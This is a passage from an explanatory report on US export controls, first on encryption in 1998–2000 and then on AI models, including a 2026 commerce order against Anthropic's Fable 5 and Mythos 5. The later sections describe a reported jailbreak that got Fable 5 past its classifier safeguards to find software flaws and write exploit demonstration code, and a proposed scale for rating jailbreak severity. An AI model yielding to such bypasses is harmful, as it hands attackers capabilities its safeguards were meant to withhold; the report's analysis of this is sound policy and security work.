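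The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed Gwin's decision in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. Unlike Fletcher's opinion, this one remained in force, so it is the stronger precedent for the claim that code is speech.

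It is also less favourable to someone who wants to publish. Fletcher had treated the rules as a prior restraint, which put almost the whole burden on the government. The Sixth Circuit chose a more lenient test, which courts use for laws regulating conduct that is partly expressive, such as burning a draft card. The government may restrict such conduct if it is pursuing a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. Under this test, code is not denied protection because of what it does, but courts consider what it does when weighing the government's reasons for controlling it. The judges said that national security could outweigh the interest in free exchange of source code. The evidence did not show whether it did, so they sent the case back for Gwin to reconsider under the new rules.

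Under the Sixth Circuit's test, the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the control would reduce it. The availability of encryption abroad bears on the second point. Clinton's 1996 order had allowed the Commerce Department to disregard comparable foreign products, but a judge applying this test could have asked how much a licence requirement achieved when anyone could download PGP from Norway. The Sixth Circuit did not try to answer that question.

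## Why did the United States relax the controls in 1999 and 2000, and what stayed?

The Clinton administration gave up most of the encryption controls by rewriting its own regulations between December 1998 and October 2000. No new law or final court ruling forced it to. By then key recovery had failed, and more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The Defense Department had also concluded that it could accept strong encryption abroad if the government could still examine American products and find out where they went. A smaller version of that arrangement remains in force in 2026.

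### The exceptions of 1998

Vice President Gore announced the first large change on 16 September 1998. It removed the key-recovery condition on 56-bit products and let more customers buy encryption of any key length. Banks in 45 countries could already do so, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998). Insurers, health-care organisations and online merchants now could too, but drug makers and arms dealers still could not. American firms could also send strong encryption to their own subsidiaries anywhere except in seven countries that the United States regarded as supporters of terrorism.

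The administration also made it easier to export "recoverable" products to companies in 42 countries. These products let a firm's own network administrator access the readable text, and no outside agent held the keys. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) puts ordinary routers and firewalls in this category. The government had started to accept features that companies were already selling, rather than insisting on the key-recovery system it had asked for.

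These changes did little for an individual abroad who downloaded a browser. That person could now get 56-bit encryption, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had broken a 56-bit key two months earlier. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, called the change "too little, too late". Customers had come to expect 128-bit keys, which seemed to cost no more to build or run than short ones.

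### The Wassenaar agreement

The United States next tried to bring other exporting countries closer to its own rules through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states, 33 at the time, that keep a common list of arms and dual-use goods to control. Each member applies the list through its own laws and makes its own licensing decisions. The list covered encryption of every strength, but it had a large exception for mass-market software of any key length.

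At a meeting in Vienna on 3 December 1998, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement removed all encryption products of 56 bits or less from the control list. They also narrowed the exception so that it covered mass-market products only up to 64 bits. The *Public Statement* (1998) mentions the "modernization of encryption controls" in half a sentence, so each government could describe the result as it liked.

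The US Commerce Department said that the Wassenaar members had closed "a significant loophole", according to USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998). Five days later the German economics ministry announced that the members had relaxed the controls. In a statement translated in Kuner's *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), the ministry said that "certain states" had failed to win special treatment for key-recovery products. It also said that the 64-bit limit would lapse after two years unless all members agreed to renew it, and that the rules for freely available software had not changed.

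Both descriptions were accurate but incomplete. Members could now require licences for 128-bit mass-market programs under the common list, but nobody could make them refuse a licence, and free programs such as GnuPG were unaffected. The internet's standards bodies took the gloomier view and deplored the new limits on encryption software in the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998).

The administration had probably not yet decided to relax the controls at the time of the Vienna meeting in December 1998. It was still persuading its allies to control the kind of program that it would let American companies sell almost everywhere 13 months later.

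### The announcement of 1999 and the rules of 2000

On 16 September 1999, a year after Gore's announcement, the White House promised to remove almost all restrictions on encryption exports. It kept three restrictions: a technical review of each product before sale, reports on where products had gone, and the power to refuse sales to foreign governments and armed forces. The administration planned to publish the regulation by 15 December, but the Congressional Research Service reported that companies, privacy groups and internet advocates criticised the draft, and that the Commerce Department broadened several provisions before issuing the rule on 14 January 2000.

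The table shows the main changes. None applied to the seven excluded countries (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria).

| Rule | What companies could export | To whom | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1998 | 56-bit products | Anyone | One review |
| 31 December 1998 | Products of any key length | US subsidiaries, and approved kinds of business in 46 countries | One review |
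| 14 January 2000 | Products of any key length | Anyone except governments | One review, with a wait of up to 30 days |
| 14 January 2000 | Retail products of any key length | Anyone, including governments | One review |
| 14 January 2000 | Published source code | Anyone | A notice to the Commerce Department |
| 19 October 2000 | Nearly all encryption | Anyone in the European Union and eight other countries | A review request, with no wait |

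The January rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), made much depend on whether a product counted as "retail". Officials looked at how widely the product sold, how it reached customers, whether customers could modify it and how much support the maker had to give. Calls to a help desk did not count as substantial support. A browser would easily qualify as retail, but a system that engineers had to install for a telephone company might not.

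The controls were loosest for published source code. An author could post code online without a review if anyone could obtain it and nobody had to pay a royalty on products made from it. The author only had to e-mail the bureau a copy or the web address by the time of posting. Public code that carried a royalty could be exported with the same notice, but unpublished code still needed a review and could go only to non-government customers.

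The bureau also dropped the requirement that websites offering published code check where each visitor's computer was. Knowingly sending code to one of the seven countries remained illegal, but posting it where people there could download it did not count as knowingly sending it. Americans could also help foreigners working with the code. A single e-mail now removed most of the difficulty for Americans who wanted to join projects such as OpenSSL and GnuPG.

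The October rule followed a June 2000 agreement by European Union members to end encryption controls on trade among themselves and with close partners. According to the Federal Register notice (2000), the United States matched this for the 15 members and for Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland. Exporters to these countries could ship as soon as they had filed a review request, and the rule treated governments there like other customers. The main exception was equipment for breaking encryption.

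That rule also let programmers give away the compiled version of a program as well as its published source code. Products whose only encryption was for short-range wireless links, such as a refrigerator with Bluetooth, no longer needed government review.

The changes soon reduced licensing. In the 2000 fiscal year the government processed 1,094 licence applications for encryption, 37 per cent fewer than the year before, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Much of the work had moved to product reviews. Between January and the end of September, officials reviewed 1,077 items with keys longer than 64 bits and classed 65 per cent of them as retail.

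### Foreign competition and the end of key recovery

The administration's explanation was mainly economic. *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999), a report to Clinton, argued that electronic commerce needed strong encryption, that foreign products were becoming more sophisticated, and that American companies had to keep their lead.

Foreign competition had been visible for years, but Clinton's 1996 order had let officials disregard it. By 1999, disregarding it had greater consequences because more customers wanted encryption for online trade and the permitted 56-bit keys had lost their credibility.

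The Commerce Department relaxed the controls without withdrawing the reasoning behind them, and it never formally admitted that foreign supply had made them ineffective. In its report for 2000, the department said that only a small number of countries could make highly sophisticated encryption, and that the controls could therefore be "very effective". In the next year's report, it conceded that the number was growing but repeated that the controls achieved their purpose. Both reports reprinted in full the 1996 order's finding on foreign availability.

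The government had so little to put in the controls' place because key recovery had failed. The 1996 bargain made sense only if companies could sell key-recovery products. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a study for the think tank New America, say that by 1997 there was overwhelming evidence against proceeding with key recovery. Once the administration had stopped demanding key-recovery plans and its allies had declined to favour such products, it could either keep the limits on key length, which the public demonstrations were discrediting, or find another reason for export controls.

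Kehl and colleagues give much of the credit to a long campaign by industry groups, privacy advocates and technical experts. They wrote during a new dispute over encrypted phones and wanted readers to repeat the campaign's success, so they had a reason to stress its role. The evidence for their view is strongest for the final text of the rule. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) acknowledges that the January rule freed more source code than the September announcement had promised, and the public criticism came between the two.

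### Pressure from Congress

Members of Congress had been introducing bills to loosen the controls since 1996. By 1999 the main one in the House was the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act (SAFE). RCR Wireless, a trade publication, reported that more than 250 of the 435 House members had sponsored it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a counterpart, PROTECT, without changes.

Diffie and Landau thought this pressure determined the timing. Five House committees had dealt with SAFE, and the bill was on its way to a vote by the full House when the White House made its announcement. In their account, the administration gave in on the substance but kept control of the details, because it could change a regulation later without asking Congress.

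The bill was less likely to pass than its list of sponsors suggests. Clinton had threatened a veto, and overriding one takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House. The House armed services and intelligence committees had also approved much more restrictive versions, so members would have had to choose between rival texts. The Wired News reporter McCullagh pointed out in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* that opponents in the Senate could have blocked a vote altogether.

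The date of the announcement is also weaker evidence of SAFE's influence than it looks. In September 1998 the White House had promised to review the policy within a year, so an announcement was due in September 1999 whatever happened to the bill. But the review did not have to produce such a large change, and pressure from Congress probably helped explain why it did. A veto would have set the president against a majority of the House and much of the computer industry a year before an election. Neither bill went any further after the administration acted.

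A popular explanation is Gore's presidential campaign. Diffie and Landau note that he needed support in Silicon Valley. McCullagh considered this too, but thought that technology executives cared more about internet taxes and lawsuits over the year-2000 computer bug. Reno could remember only about two meetings with Gore on encryption. No public document shows that the campaign changed the policy.

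### The courts, open-source software and Europe

Bernstein's victory in the appeals court, four months before the announcement, probably does not explain the whole reform. The ruling had never taken effect, and its reasoning covered only source code, while the administration's largest concession was on finished products.

The lawsuit is a better explanation for the source-code provisions of January 2000. The rehearing was due that March, and a defeat could have taken the case to the Supreme Court. Diffie and Landau believe the government was glad to avoid this. Their claim is plausible, but it rests on the timing, because the rule does not mention the case.

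The Bureau of Export Administration's stated reason was "open source" software development. Export licensing relied on one identifiable company that made a product, controlled the copies and could answer for them, so it worked badly for programs that loose groups of volunteers wrote together in many countries. Foreigners could also easily add encryption to an open-source American operating system after it left the United States. In its report for 2001, the bureau admitted that controls on open-source encryption were harder to enforce. This difficulty and the lawsuit were both grounds for the same concession, and the published documents don't show which counted for more.

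Diffie and Landau argue that European governments became unwilling to cooperate after a report for the European Parliament in April 1999 described ECHELON, an American-led network for intercepting commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies, and strong encryption was an obvious defence. This may have weakened the Vienna agreement, but the connection with the US decision to relax controls five months later is speculative.

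By contrast, the October 2000 rule was clearly a response to Europe. The Commerce Department said it wanted to ensure that European deregulation did not put American companies at a disadvantage. In January it had already promised to respond if the European Union freed its internal trade. The EU's decision came too late to explain the January rule, but the prospect of it was one more reason to relax the controls further.

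### Why the Defense Department agreed

At the announcement in September 1999, reporters asked why officials who had warned for years about strong encryption now supported its export. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, answered by citing a recent news story that claimed the White House had thrown national security overboard. He called this "completely wrong" and said that the Defense Department had written the first draft of the new strategy.

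Hamre's account fits the details of the rules, though he had an obvious interest in denying a defeat and even refused to call the new policy a relaxation. He said the department had opposed SAFE and PROTECT because they would have removed the technical review and the reports on exports, both of which the administration kept. When a reporter asked why sales to governments would still need licences, the commerce secretary cited foreign policy, and Hamre added, "Because we insisted on it."

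The department also had its own reasons to want better encryption on the market. Cohen and colleagues reported that 95 per cent of its communications used public circuits or commercial products. The export controls had weakened products sold in the United States, including those the armed forces could buy. Diffie and Landau argue that building custom products instead had become too expensive.

Diffie and Landau also suggest that the intelligence agencies had lost interest in the controls. Officials had publicly defended the controls mainly as a way to fight crime, and their proposals increasingly suited police officers, who seek access to one suspect's messages with a court order. Such access was of little use to an agency that secretly collects foreign communications in bulk. They cite no internal documents for this, but it would help explain why the Defense Department could give up key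 recovery so easily.

The agencies planned to rely more on technical skill. Hamre said they would need new tools and a significant research programme, though they "were going to have to do that anyway", and that he could not discuss parts of the budget. The administration also proposed a law to fund an FBI technical centre and keep the government's methods of obtaining readable evidence secret in court. McCullagh took this secrecy as a sign that officials meant to exploit bugs in commercial software, a reasonable inference given how often encryption products contained serious mistakes. He also reported suspicions that NSA would use product reviews to press companies for hidden weaknesses. His examples were decades-old arrangements with other companies and an unconfirmed rumour about Microsoft, so they show little about the 1999 policy.

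The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 supports the view that the intelligence agencies had adapted. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption after the attacks. If the White House had overruled unwilling agencies in 1999, this was their best chance to push for controls again. But neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress backed Gregg, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

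### The controls that remain

The January 2000 rule kept several controls, despite headlines about free export. Most products still needed a review, and exporters had to report many sales of encryption above 64 bits. They also needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments outside the later list of partners. Large routers and switches did not count as retail because, as Diffie and Landau explained, they would protect national communication systems, the main target of American communications intelligence.

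The government then eased the requirements. The October 2000 rule ended sales reports for ordinary browsers, e-mail programs and other desktop software. In June 2010, a Commerce Department rule replaced the 30-day review for less sensitive products, including most mass-market ones, with an electronic registration and an annual report in which companies classified their own products.

The Bureau of Export Administration has since become the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, the regulation that now governs most encryption exports, sorts products by how much information the government requires about them.

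| Products | Before export | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Most encryption products | The company classifies the product itself | Certain exporters send an annual list of the products they classified |
| Specialised chips, programming libraries and non-standard algorithms | The company asks BIS to classify the product | Usually no sales report |
| High-capacity network equipment, unpublished source code, hacking tools, quantum cryptography and products customised for governments | The company asks BIS to classify the product | Sales reports twice a year |

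For products in the last two rows, a company generally has to wait 30 days before exporting to most of the world. BIS can pause the wait if it wants more information. Companies can usually export without waiting to countries on a list of close partners, which the October 2000 rule created and BIS still uses. The sales reports also leave out exports to Australia, Canada and Britain.

The rules still treat governments differently from other customers for the more sensitive products. According to BIS's guidance for exporters, *License Exception ENC*, network equipment may go to "less-sensitive" government customers outside the partner countries after the wait. For more sensitive government customers, BIS can approve unlimited quantities under a special four-year licence, which may require the company to give notice before each shipment. Hacking tools and unpublished source code can go to private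 customers in most countries, but exports to governments outside the partner list need a licence.

The exception does not cover countries on two lists of embargoed and terrorism-related destinations. Companies also may not use it to release source code or encryption technology to nationals of those countries, so part of the old deemed-export control remains.

Requests and reports go to both BIS and an "encryption request coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, where NSA has its headquarters. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742*, which sets out the annual reports, still contained these instructions in August 2026. More than 25 years after the reforms, the government has a routine way to learn what encryption American companies export.

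### Did the government trade denial for information?

One reading of the reforms is that the government stopped trying to deny strong encryption to most foreigners and accepted information about it instead. Hamre came close to saying so when a reporter asked why anyone would care where a product had gone once it had left the country. He replied that the government needed to understand the "environment" to develop its tools. He also complained that companies too often submitted marketing material, and he said they would have to provide real technical information.

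The January rule fits this reading. The bureau wrote that it used reviews to classify products, "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". A company could normally ship to private customers after 30 days, even if officials had not finished their review. Officials had previously decided whether a foreign bank could have a 128-bit product, but under the new rule they could study the product and would not usually stop the bank from getting it.

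"Trade" is slightly misleading, because monitoring the industry had always been one of the controls' two main purposes. The administration kept the monitoring and gave up much of the other purpose, delay. It had rarely denied licences outright, refusing 20 applications in the 1999 fiscal year and nine in 2000. Dropping the limits on key length was the larger concession, because those limits had shaped products before anyone applied for a licence.

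The government also kept the power to block sales of network equipment and specialised products to foreign governments, where it probably valued that power most. For ordinary consumer software, it also gave up much of the information. Free downloads needed no sales report even in January 2000, and by 2010 companies were classifying most products without waiting for a review. The idea of an exchange therefore describes the bargain of 1999 fairly well, but over time the government narrowed its demands to the products that mattered most for intelligence.

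How much the information helped NSA is not public. A technical review could reveal how an American product chose its keys or where it might be weak. Reviews were less useful for open-source programs, whose code the agency could read on the web. Closed programs that foreign companies had written without American code got no review.

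## What happened when the United States put export controls on AI models?

The United States has written export controls for AI models twice. In January 2025 it added the weights of some advanced models to its list of controlled exports, but it never enforced the rule. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreigners, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone within hours. The government lifted that order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

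### The AI Diffusion Rule

The first export control on AI models was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last week. Much of the rule dealt with AI chips, but it also added the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose weights are not published, to the Commerce Department's control list. Officials wrote that such models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

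Published weights were exempt, on the same principle that had let cryptographers publish journal articles without a licence in the 1990s. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced published model. The threshold would rise whenever someone published a model that had taken more computation to train. For example, if the most advanced published model had taken 2 × 10^26 calculations to train, a closed model that took 1.5 × 10^26 would need no licence.

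A company could also take an open-weight model and train it further. The result came under the rule only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 calculations or a quarter of those used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. In the example, the limit would be 5 × 10^25.

This amounted to an automatic test of availability, whereas Clinton's 1996 order had let officials ignore evidence of availability for encryption. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Chinese developer could presumably have loosened the American control just by publishing a large enough model. But the test was crude, because computation is only a rough guide to a model's ability. A company that trained its model efficiently might have been free to export something more dangerous than any published model.

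Companies did not have to comply with the diffusion rule until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told officials not to enforce it. The Trump administration objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in a second tier, but did not mention weights. The formal repeal came 18 months later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that nobody had enforced the rule. The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether a control on weights would have worked.

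### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, which used it to defend computer systems.

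Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also hosts its models, warned officials about Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had described a "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards, in a report that remains unpublished. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the AI company had notified the government of the release several times beforehand and that officials had not objected.

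On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He wrote that the company needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

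This was an "is informed" letter, a notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. The Commerce Department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). It had never used one to control access to an AI model.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, unless they were permanent residents. Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries, but it could not check the nationality of everyone else in real time, so it shut both models off for all users. The public had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

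Rozenshtein warned that a ban on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The order would have affected fewer people, since some foreign-born staff are citizens or permanent residents.

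### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, and let their foreign employees and Anthropic's use it too, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

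In exchange, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models and to report malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

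These terms resemble the encryption bargain of 1999, but the bargain was a published regulation that applied to every company, while Anthropic's promises bound only Anthropic and were enforced by the threat of another letter.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners. A person familiar with the Anthropic order had already described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would want to defy the White House.

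### How serious was the jailbreak?

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including at least eight besides Fable 5, could also write the demonstration code. One of these was the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

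The Kimi K2.7 result matters most for export policy because Kimi is an open-weight model. If it could do everything in the report, foreigners still had that ability while Fable 5 was unavailable.

Anthropic is an interested party, however, because it wanted its models back on sale and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its account of the tests leaves out how many attempts each model needed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), from the night of the order, had mentioned only a few minor, already known flaws and not the demonstration code. The comparison also covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, not what a determined attacker might have reached by working further on the same weakness.

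Some outside support came from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who had set up programmes for reporting software flaws at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic gave her the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that Fable 5 had only found flaws, repaired them and tested the repairs, which is what defenders need AI to do. She did not consider this a bypass, and she thought Anthropic could not prevent it without making the model worse at defence.

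Moussouris had also seen export controls go wrong. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on "intrusion software" worded so broadly that they accidentally covered people who report security flaws or respond to attacks. She spent years helping to negotiate exemptions. The Fable order made her want to revive the 1990s T-shirts labelled as munitions. Her judgment is worth more than Anthropic's own, but Anthropic chose her to read the report, and experts who might have disagreed with her could not see it.

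Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. The first 126 signatories included at least 26 current and former heads of security, by SC Media's count, and a former NSA official responsible for AI.

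Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is good evidence of what security professionals could already do with other models, but not of how serious this jailbreak was. Stamos told reporters that only the Mythos models could turn findings like these into fully autonomous attacks (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026), which is a significant exception to "not uniquely good". The security entrepreneur Zack Korman criticized the letter for contradicting itself and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway.

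According to Defense One (2026), the signatories wanted officials to make rules through a democratic process, with advice from industry and academia, and to give companies "appropriate time" to fix a problem before acting.

### The government's case

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, gave the first detailed defence of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he said in posts on X the next day that the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks thought the jailbreak could make a "cyber weapon" operable, and he presented the order as a reluctant last resort.

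One official answered the comparison with other models by telling Axios that rival models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release widely. On this view, it hardly mattered that a weaker model could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report. A small gap in the safeguards might be a sign of larger ones, and Anthropic had conceded that someone would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

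This is a reasonable worry, but nothing public shows that anyone reached Mythos-level abilities through Fable 5. It also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. Semafor's reporting suggests that officials included Mythos 5 because they feared Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

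Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Kessler said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for such assessments. He also said the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter because the law did not require it.

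Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That does not necessarily contradict Kessler, since officials can think a safeguard is strong and still consider the model too dangerous. But outsiders could not weigh the two accounts. In August the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026) released a letter in which five senators complained of an "undisclosed national security concern" and asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk.

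Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about whether security was the real reason (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). But the government lifted the order in less than three weeks and also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which a grudge against Anthropic would not easily explain.

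Kessler told the committee that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for reviewing advanced models across the government, Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. In the meantime, he said, companies that ignored the voluntary testing arrangements in a June executive order now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

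### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute was about what counts as a serious jailbreak, which the industry had not agreed on. Anthropic bases its own definition on Fable 5's safeguards, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request within that margin, where the answer is unlikely to do harm. A more serious jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks many.

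Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor but still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. This confirms part of Moussouris's warning, because the fix made the model less useful to defenders.

Anthropic then proposed a severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

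| Criterion | Lower severity | Higher severity |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can look it up online |

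The first criterion is effectively a test of foreign availability. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on it because, by Anthropic's comparison, Kimi K2.7 could do the same things. A jailbreak's score would also fall once an open-weight model catches up, because the jailbreak would then give attackers much less that is new.

Under the last criterion, a jailbreak becomes more severe when more people know about it, so researchers who publish one raise its score even though the model has not changed. The higher score may be accurate, but it gives developers a reason to discourage publication, and without publication outsiders can't check whether the developer scored the jailbreak fairly. The companies drafting the scale also have a commercial interest in low scores for their own models. The government has not promised to follow the scale when it decides whether to restrict a model.

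### Is answering a prompt an export?

When someone in Paris sends a question to a model on an American server and gets an answer, it is not obvious that anything covered by export law has left the country. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented because it applied laws written for technology transfers to mere use of a model. Rozenshtein distinguished between the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model, each of which raises a different legal problem.

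| What might count as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with them directly | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Certain outputs, such as attack code | Users who obtain those outputs | Lutnick restricted the models and named no outputs |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules |

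Lutnick chose the broadest version. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an online essay in the Harvard Law Review, was sceptical that the regulations supported it. To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government had to rely on the concept of a deemed export, which requires the "release" of controlled technology or source code. Fable 5's users see neither its weights nor its source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security had explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release.

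The essay suggests that the government could have cited distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of doing this. If a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through its answers, giving it access begins to look like slowly transferring the technology. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the executable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. And because distillation takes so many questions, it would be a better reason to limit bulk use than to bar a foreign student from asking a single question.

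The legal powers Lutnick cited added to the doubt. One was a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but he applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The other was a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter from two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, who asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the provision's public notice process. They also asked whether open-weight models had the same capability that worried officials in Anthropic's models.

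In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein took this as a sign that the House thought a new law was needed to cover remote use, though lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

The Bureau of Industry and Security took a safer approach in November 2026, in the same rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule. It wanted to stop companies based in China and some other countries from renting large amounts of American computing power in foreign data centres. It required a licence for the chips that the data centres use, rather than treating the rental as an export. Chips are physical goods that plainly cross a border, so this avoids the question that the Anthropic order raised.

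### Legion's lawsuit

A court might have answered the question in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. Legion, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported that Legion argued the government had exceeded its authority under the export-control statute and other laws. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction.

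The controls ended a week later. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge decided whether answering a prompt is an export. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

Bernstein's lawsuit had also ended without a final ruling, but it lasted eight years and produced several opinions, whereas Legion had seven days. If the government can impose a control by letter and lift it within weeks, customers may never get a ruling, and a developer that needs officials' goodwill to get its model back has good reason to negotiate instead of suing.

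### What the order could and could not switch off

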